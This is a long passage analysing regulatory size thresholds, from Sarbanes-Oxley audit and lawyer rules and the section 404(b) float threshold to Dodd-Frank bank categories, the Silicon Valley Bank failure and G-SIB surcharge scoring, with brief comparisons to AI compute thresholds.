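Section 203 bars the partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it from working on the same company's audit for more than five years in a row. A new partner may notice problems that a predecessor had learned to overlook, but also needs time to understand the business. The rule is hardest on small firms, which may have no other partner with the right experience. The SEC therefore exempted firms with fewer than five listed audit clients and fewer than ten partners, if the PCAOB reviews each of those audits at least every three years. A firm with four listed clients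 that takes on a fifth must start rotating partners on all five.

Section 104 requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The threshold is based on the number of clients regardless of their size, so a firm with 101 tiny clients is inspected every year, while one that audits five enormous companies may wait three years. Congress allowed for this by letting the PCAOB change the schedule by rule and carry out special inspections at any time.

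Inspectors examine selected audits and the firm's system of quality control. They publish part of what they find, but criticism of the quality-control system stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem within twelve months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may never learn that their company's auditor had weak controls.

Audit firms could have avoided inspection by being based abroad. In 2003, foreign regulators objected to the PCAOB's plans to register and inspect firms in their countries. The US Congress has since required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for two years in a row. Because the United States has little power over the foreign authority, the penalty falls on the company, which can choose another auditor.

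### Public interest entities

The Act selects auditors by whether their clients report to the SEC. The International Federation of Accountants had meanwhile introduced a broader category, the "public interest entity", to cover private organisations whose accounts matter to many people. In the current international ethics code, this category includes companies whose shares trade publicly, institutions that take deposits from the public, insurers that serve the public, and any others that national law adds.

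All professional accountants have the same basic duties under this code, such as integrity and objectivity, but those who audit public interest entities have stricter independence rules. They may not provide a client with a service if they might then have to audit their own work, whereas the auditor of an ordinary private company can sometimes provide such a service if safeguards are in place. Key audit partners must leave the audit after seven years, compared with five under the American statute.

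An insurer with two million policyholders and no traded shares is a public interest entity under the international code. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, its auditor stays in the lighter tier unless the insurer has to report to the SEC for another reason, such as publicly sold bonds. The stricter rules exist because many people depend on accounts they can't check, and the international category fits that reason better. But it is harder to define, and NASBA quotes the AICPA's warning that, on some definitions, tens of thousands of organisations could qualify. Extending the category to hospitals, charities or large family companies would mean defining, for each group, which ones matter enough to include.

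### Fears that the rules would spread

Small practices worried that the stricter rules would eventually apply to them too. James Castellano, chairman of the AICPA, warned of a "cascade" two weeks after the Act became law, according to Accounting Today's *Castellano* (2002). He was a partner in a St. Louis firm of the kind he thought was at risk. The AICPA formed a committee to monitor the states and argued that they should not automatically copy the Act's rules in *A Reasoned Approach to Reform* (2003), a collection of papers on partner rotation, peer review, ethics and consulting.

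The AICPA argued that private companies' accounts have fewer readers, who usually know the business and can ask questions. A bank that lent to a local manufacturer could demand extra documents, while someone who owned fifty shares in Enron couldn't. The AICPA also expected compulsory rotation to force sole practitioners and many small firms to stop auditing, because they had no second partner to take over. It expected small businesses to pay more for audits as a result.

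NASBA argued the opposing case by asking whether some people should have less protection from possible wrongdoing by licensed accountants. It noted that state boards handled thousands of disciplinary cases a year, most of them involving clients that were not public companies. That is partly because there are so many more such clients, but the cases do show that the scandals at listed companies were not evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

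Some industry leaders thought the cascade was inevitable. David Costello, NASBA's president, predicted in Accounting Today's *Sarbanes-Oxley's "Cascade" in Full Swing, Melancon Warns* that every state would do something. The AICPA also worried that federal agencies might extend similar restrictions from auditors of government bodies to auditors of banks and other regulated businesses.

#### What the states did

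Many states considered new rules, but far fewer passed them. Mondaq's *Sarbanes and the States* lists fifteen that considered legislation, including California, New York, Texas and Illinois. Lawmakers often concluded that the federal rules were too burdensome for small businesses or irrelevant to them. California was enthusiastic at first, but business lobbying wore that enthusiasm down, and the law it passed was narrower than the original proposal. Accounting Today's *Trying to Shut Off the Faucet* concluded at the time that the feared trickle-down had not really happened.

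Illinois went further with Public Act 93-683, which affected firms providing both audits and consulting to private companies, according to Accounting Today's *The Trickle Down Continues*. The article predicted that accountants would have to justify combining the two services and that some clients would hire a second firm for the consulting. Ohio added no requirements, according to Smart Business.

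The fear of copying was therefore reasonable but exaggerated. Section 209 probably helped limit copying, because opponents of state bills could quote it. They could also quote Senator Paul Sarbanes, a co-sponsor of the Act, who said its standards were not meant to apply automatically to firms without public clients. Lobbying by small firms and their clients also helped, so the result doesn't show that a clause like section 209 would be enough on its own.

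#### Effects through the market for audits

The Act also raised audit prices for small organisations without changing their legal duties. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* describes research by Raphael Duguay, Michael Minnis and Andrew Sutherland on private companies and non-profits. Listed companies suddenly needed more work from their auditors, and the supply of trained accountants couldn't grow as quickly, so audits became more expensive for everyone who used the same firms.

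Duguay and his colleagues found that annual increases in non-profits' audit fees more than doubled, so a charity whose fees had been rising by 3 per cent a year would see them rise by more than 6 per cent. Although the law was intended to make accounts more trustworthy, it led private companies, which it did not cover, to use accounts checked by an outside accountant 12 per cent less often when they borrowed from banks.

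The market later adjusted, as accounting firms increasingly specialised their offices by type of client and non-profits moved away from auditors that worked mainly for listed companies. The number of firms serving non-profits rose by 26 per cent, and the concentration of that market fell by more than half within five years and stayed at the lower level until the data ended in 2013. Andersen's collapse also removed one of the five largest firms in 2002, so it is difficult to attribute the whole change to the Act. Still, a tier that draws on scarce specialists can raise costs for those it exempts.

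### Section 307 and the lawyers

Critics asked why so few of the lawyers for Enron and other companies had warned the directors. Section 307 required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers "appearing and practicing before the Commission" on behalf of issuers. The SEC (2003) did so in rules known as Part 205, which took effect on 5 August 2003.

A lawyer covered by the rules who finds evidence of a serious breach of securities law or of a duty to shareholders must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If that person does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must take the matter to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the whole board. Lawyers call this "reporting up". The rules also permit, but do not require, a lawyer to tell the SEC in certain circumstances. This is called "reporting out".

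The tier for lawyers has a less clear boundary than the one for auditors, because lawyers do not register with the SEC. In *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cramton, Cohen and Koniak examine whether the rules apply to lawyers who do not specialise in securities law or never sign a document filed with the SEC. An employment lawyer who drafts a paragraph about a lawsuit for a company's annual report might be covered without expecting it.

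Lawyers also have no equivalent of the PCAOB to check whether they fulfill the federal duty that Section 307 gave them. An SEC speech in November 2003 described a broad consensus that lawyers should be gatekeepers in large public companies, and noted that auditors now had a new institution to monitor them.

The SEC had originally proposed a stricter rule, called "noisy withdrawal", that would have required a lawyer to resign and notify the SEC if the client ignored a serious violation. The SEC left this proposal undecided when it adopted the other rules. Moser, who chaired the American Bar Association's task force on section 307, argued that rules of this kind would turn lawyers from trusted advisers into informers, and that companies might then stop asking for legal advice when they needed it most. His argument is strongest when a client wants to obey the law but is unsure how, and much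 weaker when the client has already rejected its lawyer's advice at every level.

### The change for all lawyers

States regulate lawyers, but most base their rules on models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). In August 2003, the month the SEC's rules took effect, the ABA's House of Delegates amended two of these model rules, which apply to lawyers in general, not only those who deal with the SEC.

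The first change lets a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a client's crime or fraud, if the client used the lawyer's services to commit it. The second applies to lawyers for companies and other organisations. A lawyer who knows of a violation likely to cause the organisation substantial injury must now normally report it up, and may in some cases report out if the highest authority fails to act. This rule is wider than the SEC's Part 205 but has a higher trigger, because the lawyer must know of the violation, while Part 205 applies to credible evidence of one.

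The timing suggests that the narrow rule led to the wider one, and some direct evidence supports this. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, supported the amendments and said its members were watching the SEC's entry into the regulation of lawyers with great concern. Press reports at the time attributed the vote to a desire to combat corporate fraud and to avoid tougher SEC rules. A profession that strengthened its own code could argue that it needed less federal supervision.

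The content of the amendments was older, however. An ABA commission had proposed the confidentiality changes before Enron collapsed, and the House of Delegates had rejected an early version in 2001. According to the Conference of Chief Justices' *Resolution 9*, the commission's proposals matched the existing rules of 42 states. After Enron, the ABA had also set up a task force on corporate responsibility, which dealt with reporting up. The task force's preliminary report came two weeks before the Act became law, based on the date given in an ABA letter to the SEC. *Changes to Model Rules and New Corporate Governance Resolution* (Little, 2003) calls the amendments a reaction to corporate malfeasance.

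The scandals were therefore a cause of both rules, and little of the wider rule's wording came from section 307. But section 307 may have determined whether the wider rule passed. The confidentiality amendment won by 218 votes to 201, so nine delegates could have reversed the result by changing sides. Either fear of further SEC rules or the memory of Enron could easily have swayed that many.

Each state then had to decide whether to adopt the new model, so the vote alone bound no lawyer. In 2006 the New York City Bar Association was still urging New York to adopt the amendments, including a duty to inform the board when a company dismisses a lawyer for reporting up. Lawyers for listed companies had a mandatory federal rule within about a year of the Act, but New York, where many of them work, did not adopt a code based on the ABA's model, with a rule on reporting up, until April 2009.

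### Section 404(b): a $75 million threshold among listed companies

The Act also led to a tier within the group of listed companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. For example, a company might bar the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to examine and report on the managers' assessment.

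Congress had made no exception for small companies. But the SEC phased the section in by size, starting in late 2004 with companies that had a public float of at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed the date for smaller ones. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Challenges for Small Companies* (2006) lists the extensions. Managers of small companies eventually had to make their own assessments, but the auditor's report never became compulsory for them, and in 2010 Congress made that exemption permanent.

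Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold:

public float = share price × shares not held by insiders

Companies measure their float once a year, on the last business day of their second financial quarter. A company with 10 million outside shares at $7.60 has a float of $76 million and is over the threshold. If its directors buy 200,000 of those shares before that day, the float falls to about $74.5 million. A fall in the share price to $7.45 would have the same effect. The float is easy to calculate, but companies can influence it without becoming any less risky to investors.

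#### Costs and benefits near the threshold

Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. Companies with a float just above $75 million had to comply in 2004, while similar companies just below it could wait, so a difference between the two groups was probably due to section 404. Some companies might have reduced their float to avoid complying, so he also used their float in 2002, before the SEC had tied the section to the threshold.

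Iliev found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold. Their managers also reported earnings more conservatively, as Congress had wanted after inflated earnings misled investors in Enron and WorldCom. But on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies. Investors apparently thought more reliable accounts were worth less than the cost of compliance.

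The study is good evidence about companies close to $75 million in the first year, but weaker evidence about large companies, which can spread the fixed cost of an audit over much more revenue. Companies above the threshold also had to begin the managers' assessment at the same time, so the doubled fees can't be attributed to section 404(b) alone. In 2007, the PCAOB also replaced its original, very detailed standard for these audits with a simpler one.

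More recent figures are lower. GAO found that companies without an exemption spent 19 per cent more on compliance than exempt companies, and that the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller firms. It warned that the data are limited, because auditors usually charge one fee for the whole audit and a company that buys new accounting software may use it for many purposes besides internal controls.

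#### Companies that stayed small

An exemption can also change the behaviour of companies that don't yet have to comply. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies that had a reason to stay below $75 million with a control group. The companies near the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings.

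Some of these responses do much more harm than others. When a director buys some shares, the business changes little. A company that cancels a new factory to avoid an audit requirement gives up real growth, which also hurts its workers and customers. A company that makes its results look worse gives investors less accurate information, which is the problem the Act was supposed to solve.

Dhammika Dharmapala looked for the same behaviour in the distribution of companies by size. Standard databases do not report public float fully, so he collected it from the annual reports of a large sample of companies for 1993 to 2015. He then looked for what economists call bunching, which here means more companies just below $75 million than a smooth distribution would predict. Suppose the smooth distribution predicts 40 companies in each $1 million band near the threshold. If there are 48 between $74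 million and $75 million but only 33 in the next band up, some companies have probably kept their float down to stay below the threshold.

There was no detectable bunching at $75 million before the Act. Companies near the threshold appeared to have reduced their float by about $1.7 million, according to Dharmapala (2016), *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, and the working paper behind it. Dharmapala inferred that complying would have cost each of them a net $4 million to $6 million in present value over all future years.

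His later versions, which led to *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (2022), are more cautious. Dharmapala still finds statistically significant bunching after the Act, but calls it relatively modest. Most of it occurred from 2003 to 2009, and it had almost disappeared in 2010 to 2015. He also says that the amount of bunching cannot establish the cost of compliance by itself, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. Many companies will do it to avoid even a small burden if it costs little, but few will do it to avoid even a large burden if it costs a lot. He nonetheless thinks the results cast some doubt on claims that the burden is very heavy.

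The disappearance of bunching is surprising, because staying below the line became more valuable when Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Cheaper audits after 2007 may partly explain it. Companies may also have found it less worthwhile to stay below the line permanently than to do so for another year or two while they prepared.

A study by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and a colleague, summarised by the Cato Institute, finds significant bunching at public floats of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, each of which triggers different duties. In an article from Columbia Business School, Ewens suggests that the costs are not high enough for companies to manipulate their float for ever. A company that wants to grow will eventually cross the threshold. This fits Dharmapala's results and suggests that the thresholds delay growth more than they permanently limit it, at least for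 successful companies. Lasting harm is still possible if a company postpones an investment and then never makes it.

### Moving the threshold

The $75 million figure has stayed in the rules since 2002, but Congress and the SEC have exempted more companies from needing an auditor's report on their controls. In 2012 Congress exempted "emerging growth companies", which are newly listed companies below certain limits on revenue and size, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a float below $700 million. A biotechnology company worth $500 million with no drug on sale, for example, no longer needed the report.

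These additions addressed a weakness in using float alone, since a company with a high share price may have little revenue to pay for an audit. But they also made the system more complicated. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Filer Status Framework* counts five overlapping categories of company, some with different thresholds for entry and exit. For example, a company that enters a category when its float crosses $75 million stays there until its float falls below $60 million. This gap keeps a company's duties from changing every year as its share price moves up and down, and it means that a company already above the threshold can't leave the category by slightly reducing its float.

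In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change, under which only a "large accelerated filer" would need the auditor's report and the float required for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. For an established company with ordinary revenue, the section 404(b) threshold would in effect rise from $75 million to $2 billion. Adjusting $75 million for inflation from 2002 to 2026 gives only about $140 million, so the proposal would go far beyond an inflation update and cover far fewer companies.

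According to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the SEC estimates that 19.2 per cent of about 6,000 companies would be in the top tier. These roughly 1,150 companies account for 93.5 per cent of the total public float, so the SEC could remove the auditor's report from four-fifths of companies while keeping it for nearly all the money that outside investors have at risk. That is less reassuring for someone with most of their savings in one of the smaller companies. The figures also don't show how fraud is distributed, and it could be more common where fewer people are watching.

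The proposal would also make the threshold harder to manipulate. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* explains that a company would calculate its float from the average share price over ten trading days instead of a single day's price, and would change category only after being above or below the threshold for two years in a row. Directors who want to avoid the audit would therefore have to keep the float down for longer. Morrison Foerster also explains that a company would need to have reported to the SEC for 60 months, instead of 12, before entering the top tier. A company that grows very quickly would therefore stay in the lighter tier for its first five years of reporting, even if its float reached $50 billion.

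The SEC asked for comments on the $2 billion figure and on the effects of exempting so many more companies, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. The existing thresholds apply until the SEC adopts a final rule. Even then, the Act's other duties would remain. Auditors of the exempt companies would still have to register with the PCAOB, rotate partners and refuse the banned consulting work, because those duties depend on whether the client is an issuer, not on its size.

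## Large banks: the line moved from $50 billion to $250 billion

Every American bank needs a charter and must follow basic rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress added a stricter tier for large banks. Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies (parent companies of one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets.

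The Federal Reserve says the standards cover capital, liquidity, stress testing and resolution planning. Liquidity means having enough cash, or assets that sell quickly, to repay people who want their money back. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession or market crash. A resolution plan explains how the authorities could close the bank without harming the rest of the financial system.

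### Size as a proxy for danger

Assets are easy to measure because banks already report them every quarter, and a bank's size has some connection to the danger it poses. If a large bank fails, it hurts more customers, and fewer rivals are big enough to buy it.

Critics objected that two banks of the same size can pose very different risks. Suppose two banks each have $60 billion in assets. One lends to local households and gets its money from insured savings accounts, so its depositors have little reason to panic. The other trades derivatives and borrows from investment funds that can demand repayment the next morning. The second is much more likely to spread trouble to other firms, but both had the same status under the $50 billion threshold. The Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury, made this objection in a 2017 paper, *Size Alone Is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically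 Important Banks*. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also came to think that $50 billion was too low.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it saw a reason to. If the threshold had grown with the US economy since 2010, it would have been only about $69 billion. Congress went much further than that, deciding that banks of $60 billion or $90 billion did not belong in the stricter tier.

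### The four categories of 2019

The Federal Reserve used its new discretion in a 2019 regulation known as the tailoring rule, which sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives the main cut-offs. Apart from size, the rule considers four measures:

- cross-jurisdictional activity, which is what the bank owes to and is owed by people abroad;
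- weighted short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large lenders that the bank must soon repay, with the least stable kinds counting most;
- assets held outside its banking business;
- off-balance-sheet exposure, such as promises to lend in future.

| Category | Which banks | Liquidity coverage ratio | Federal Reserve stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks on the list of globally important banks | Full | Every year |
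| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-jurisdictional activity | Full | Every year |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in any of the other three measures | 85 per cent of the full requirement; full if short-term wholesale funding reaches $75 billion | Every year |
| IV | All others with at least $100 billion in assets | None; 70 per cent if short-term wholesale funding reaches $50 billion | Every two years |

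A bank moves into a higher category if it meets any one of that category's conditions, but the FRONTIER Act would put an AI developer in a higher tier only if both its revenue and its spending were high enough.

SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had about $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022, so size alone put it in Category IV. None of its other measures had reached the $75 billion that would have moved it to Category III. But its average short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion that December, so from the last quarter of 2023 it would have had to meet 70 per cent of the liquidity requirement for the largest banks. SVB failed in March 2023, before that requirement applied.

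### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021, according to the review the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks after the bank failed. Its customers were mostly technology companies funded by venture capital. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so those depositors could lose money if the bank failed.

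SVB had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold some of them at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day. Two days later the government declared that the failure threatened the whole financial system and guaranteed all SVB's deposits, including uninsured ones. Five years earlier, Congress had stopped applying the enhanced standards automatically to banks of this size.

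#### Rules that no longer applied

The Federal Reserve compared SVB's duties on 1 March 2023 with those it would have had if neither Congress nor the regulators had changed the rules.

| Subject | SVB in March 2023 | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | No requirement yet | Full requirement |
| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Every quarter | Every month |
| Federal Reserve stress test | First one due in 2024, then every two years | Every year from 2020 |
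| Company-run stress tests of capital | None | Twice a year |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Could leave them out of its capital | Had to deduct them |
| Resolution plan for the parent company | None | Required |

Only some of these differences came from the $50 billion threshold, under which SVB would have faced the stress tests and had to file the resolution plan. The full liquidity coverage ratio and the deduction of bond losses came from a separate test in the regulators' own rules, which applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure had passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020.

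Foreign exposure had little to do with SVB's failure, so the old rules would have covered the bank partly by luck, because their threshold for foreign exposure happened to be low enough. None of the 2019 measures directly captures the causes of the failure either, since none counts losses from rising interest rates or uninsured deposits as such.

Some rules that did apply to SVB took effect slowly. Its four-quarter average of assets passed $100 billion in 2021, but the Category IV liquidity rules began only in the third quarter of 2022, and the first Federal Reserve stress test was three years away. A bank that had grown steadily could have used that time to prepare, but SVB grew, got into trouble and collapsed before the transition was over.

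#### The estimated shortfall

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the money it might have to pay out in a difficult month:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB would have been at about 91 per cent of the full requirement in December 2022, roughly $8 billion short, and at about 83 per cent in February 2023, $14 billion short. SVB would have met the lighter, 70 per cent version, which was due to start later in 2023, in every month of the year before it failed.

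The Yale Program on Financial Stability, whose work Finadium summarises, estimated a wider gap. Using public accounts, it put the ratio at 75 per cent at the end of 2022, a shortfall of $18 billion. The Federal Reserve had the bank's confidential monthly reports, which makes its figure more reliable, but both estimates put SVB below the old requirement.

Meeting the requirement would not have been enough for SVB to survive the run. If $14 billion was about 17 per cent of the outflows the rule assumed, the rule assumed about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The rule's main benefit would probably have come before the run. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and test whether it could turn its assets into cash, so managers, investors and supervisors might have acted months earlier.

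The capital rule would also have had a limited effect. Deducting the losses of about $2.5 billion on bonds available for sale would have cut SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent at the end of 2022, still well above the 7 per cent it needed, including the standard buffer. SVB's total losses on securities exceeded its capital, so most must have been on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. The earlier rules did not deduct those losses either.

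Annual stress tests might not have revealed the problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, while rising rates caused part of SVB's losses.

The Federal Reserve concludes that the changes created a weaker framework for a bank like SVB, and the table supports that. It is more cautious about what the stricter rules would have achieved, noting that SVB might have limited its size or foreign exposure to avoid them. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) also warns that staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight.

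### Supervisors who did not use their powers

Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who had voted for the 2019 rule, gave a different explanation in a May 2023 speech, saying that supervisors and managers had both neglected long-standing risks, according to Reg Report's *Regulators need to take fresh look at recent bank failures* (2023). On this view, examiners already had the power to make SVB fix its problems, whatever its category. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* likewise rejects the idea that the 2018 law was a main cause, and puts more weight on inflation and rising interest rates.

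A Federal Reserve list of warnings shows that examiners formally ordered SVB to improve its liquidity management in November 2021. But the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, nine months later. SVB was also failing its own liquidity stress test, which was required even in Category IV. A stricter tier would have given examiners more rules to enforce, but they were already slow to enforce the existing ones.

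Bowman later became vice chair for supervision and commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. According to its first findings, which she announced in September 2026, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling blamed confusion about who could make decisions and a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Starling also found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delay in acting.

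Both reviews came from people with some stake in the answer. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first under Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, although none of them had supervised SVB directly. Bowman chose the firm Starling for the second. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the main architect of the 2019 rule. The Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced its findings, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

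The two accounts also address partly different questions, so both can be right. Starling examined why supervisors were slow, while much of the 2023 review covered what the rules required. The questions are connected because a tier can affect how closely officials watch a company as well as what the company has to do. According to an internal presentation described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, SVB's place in the lowest category brought it fewer examination resources. If officials treat a lower tier as a sign of lower risk, they may look least carefully at a firm that has outgrown that tier.

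### Scoring the global banks

Category I has no asset threshold of its own. It consists of the US banks that regulators consider globally systemically important, a group they identify with a score. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, designed the method after the 2008 crisis. It looks at five subjects, each worth a fifth of the score:

| Subject | What it measures |
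|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including some that are not on the balance sheet |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and debts across borders |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to, borrowing from and securities links with other financial firms |
| Substitutability | Services that others would struggle to replace, such as processing payments |
| Complexity | Derivatives, trading securities and assets that are hard to value |

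For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's cross-border claims scores 300 on that indicator. If its scores on the five subjects were 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100, its overall score would be their average, 300.

A bank with a score of at least 130 joins the list and must hold extra capital, known as a surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The rate is 1 per cent for a score from 130 to 229, 1.5 per cent up to 329, 2 per cent up to 429 and 2.5 per cent up to 529. A bank with a score of 300 and $600 billion in risk-weighted assets must therefore hold an extra $9 billion.

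The score addresses the main objection to the $50 billion threshold, because two banks of equal size can get very different scores. It also makes the burden rise in steps within the tier. But calculating it requires a lot of data, and weighting the factors equally is a judgement, because nobody can show that complexity matters exactly as much as size.

American banks calculate a second score and apply whichever surcharge is higher. The American method replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, and multiplies each amount by a fixed coefficient instead of comparing it with other banks' amounts. A bank that grows at the same rate as its rivals therefore sees its score rise under the American method, while its score under the international method stays the same. Kumar and Manning described the same choice between a relative and a fixed threshold for training compute.

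### Choosing non-banks one at a time

Some of the companies that nearly brought down the financial system in 2008 were not banks. The insurer AIG, for example, had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities but could not pay what it owed. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore let a group of senior regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, put an individual non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten US financial stability. At least two-thirds of the members had to agree, including the Treasury secretary.

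The council used a numerical filter to decide which companies to examine. Under guidance from 2012, it started with companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other conditions, such as $20 billion in debt. Two more stages of analysis followed, in which the company could argue its case. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a similar initial filter.

The council designated four companies this way: AIG, General Electric's finance arm GE Capital, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 a federal judge in Washington, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation for two main reasons. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.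 The judge thought a heavy cost could affect whether the designation was sensible, especially if it weakened the company.

The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. By then GE Capital had sold most of its business and the council had lifted its designation, which suggests that designation can push a company to become less dangerous. AIG's designation ended in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018, leaving no non-banks under this form of supervision.

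Case-by-case designation can consider facts that a formula leaves out, and a company can't avoid it by staying $1 below a published number. But it is slow, and the regulator has to defend its reasoning each time, sometimes in court. The council spent years on four companies and lost in court over one of them, MetLife, in a case that turned on the council's reasoning and not on MetLife's size, which the company did not dispute.

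### How banks behave near the lines

In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson compared banks near the Act's thresholds with banks further away, before and after the Act. Besides the $50 billion threshold, the Act had one at $10 billion, where banks faced a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit-card payments and came under a new consumer regulator. Banks approaching a threshold grew more slowly, in total assets and in lending, and charged more for loans.

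The comparison with other banks matters because the whole industry was recovering from a crisis and lending was weak everywhere. It can't rule out every other explanation, since a $45 billion bank may differ from a $25 billion one for reasons unrelated to regulation. But the pattern matches what studies of section 404(b) found among small listed companies. The pattern also means that customers bore some of the burden of the tier, through higher interest or loans they didn't get.

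New York Community Bancorp, for example, kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years, and its managers openly discussed the cost of crossing the threshold. After Congress raised the threshold, the bank bought Flagstar Bank and then part of the failed Signature Bank, and its assets passed $100 billion. In January 2024 it cut its dividend sharply, partly to build up the capital and liquidity expected of a Category IV bank, and its share price collapsed. Bad property loans also contributed to the collapse.

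Banks on the global list have a different option. For most indicators, the international score has traditionally used figures from the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by reducing its activity in December and expanding again in January. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank looked for this in banks' quarterly figures in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (first published in 2019). They found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the year end, whereas a bank that was really becoming less important should show a lasting fall. The drop was larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

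A small change can be enough to lower a bank's surcharge. Suppose a bank scores 335 and holds 6 per cent of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties arrange directly instead of on an exchange. This indicator makes up one-fifteenth of the score. If the bank cuts these contracts by about 15 per cent before the reporting date, its score falls by 6 points to 329 and its surcharge falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent. With $600 billion in risk-weighted assets, it needs $3 billion less capital, even if it rebuilds the whole position in January.

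When several large banks withdraw from a market in the same week to lower their scores, their customers may find it harder to borrow or trade. The ranking of banks also becomes less accurate, because the banks that are best at adjusting look safer than they are. Using an average over the year, as the Federal Reserve proposed for American banks in 2023, would remove most of the benefit of a December cut. Smaller steps in the surcharge would also help, since a bank would gain less by dropping one step.

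### The thresholds in late 2026

The law still sets the main threshold at $250 billion and allows discretion from $100 billion, according to a footnote in a Federal Reserve proposal (Federal Register, 2026). The cut-offs for the four categories had not risen with prices or economic growth since 2019, but the Federal Reserve planned to change that.

Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman said on 6 October that the Fed would consider proposals later in the year to update its asset thresholds for inflation and economic growth, then adjust them every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The five-year adjustments were still under consideration on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The House Financial Services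 Committee had passed a bill to index the thresholds, according to *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026).

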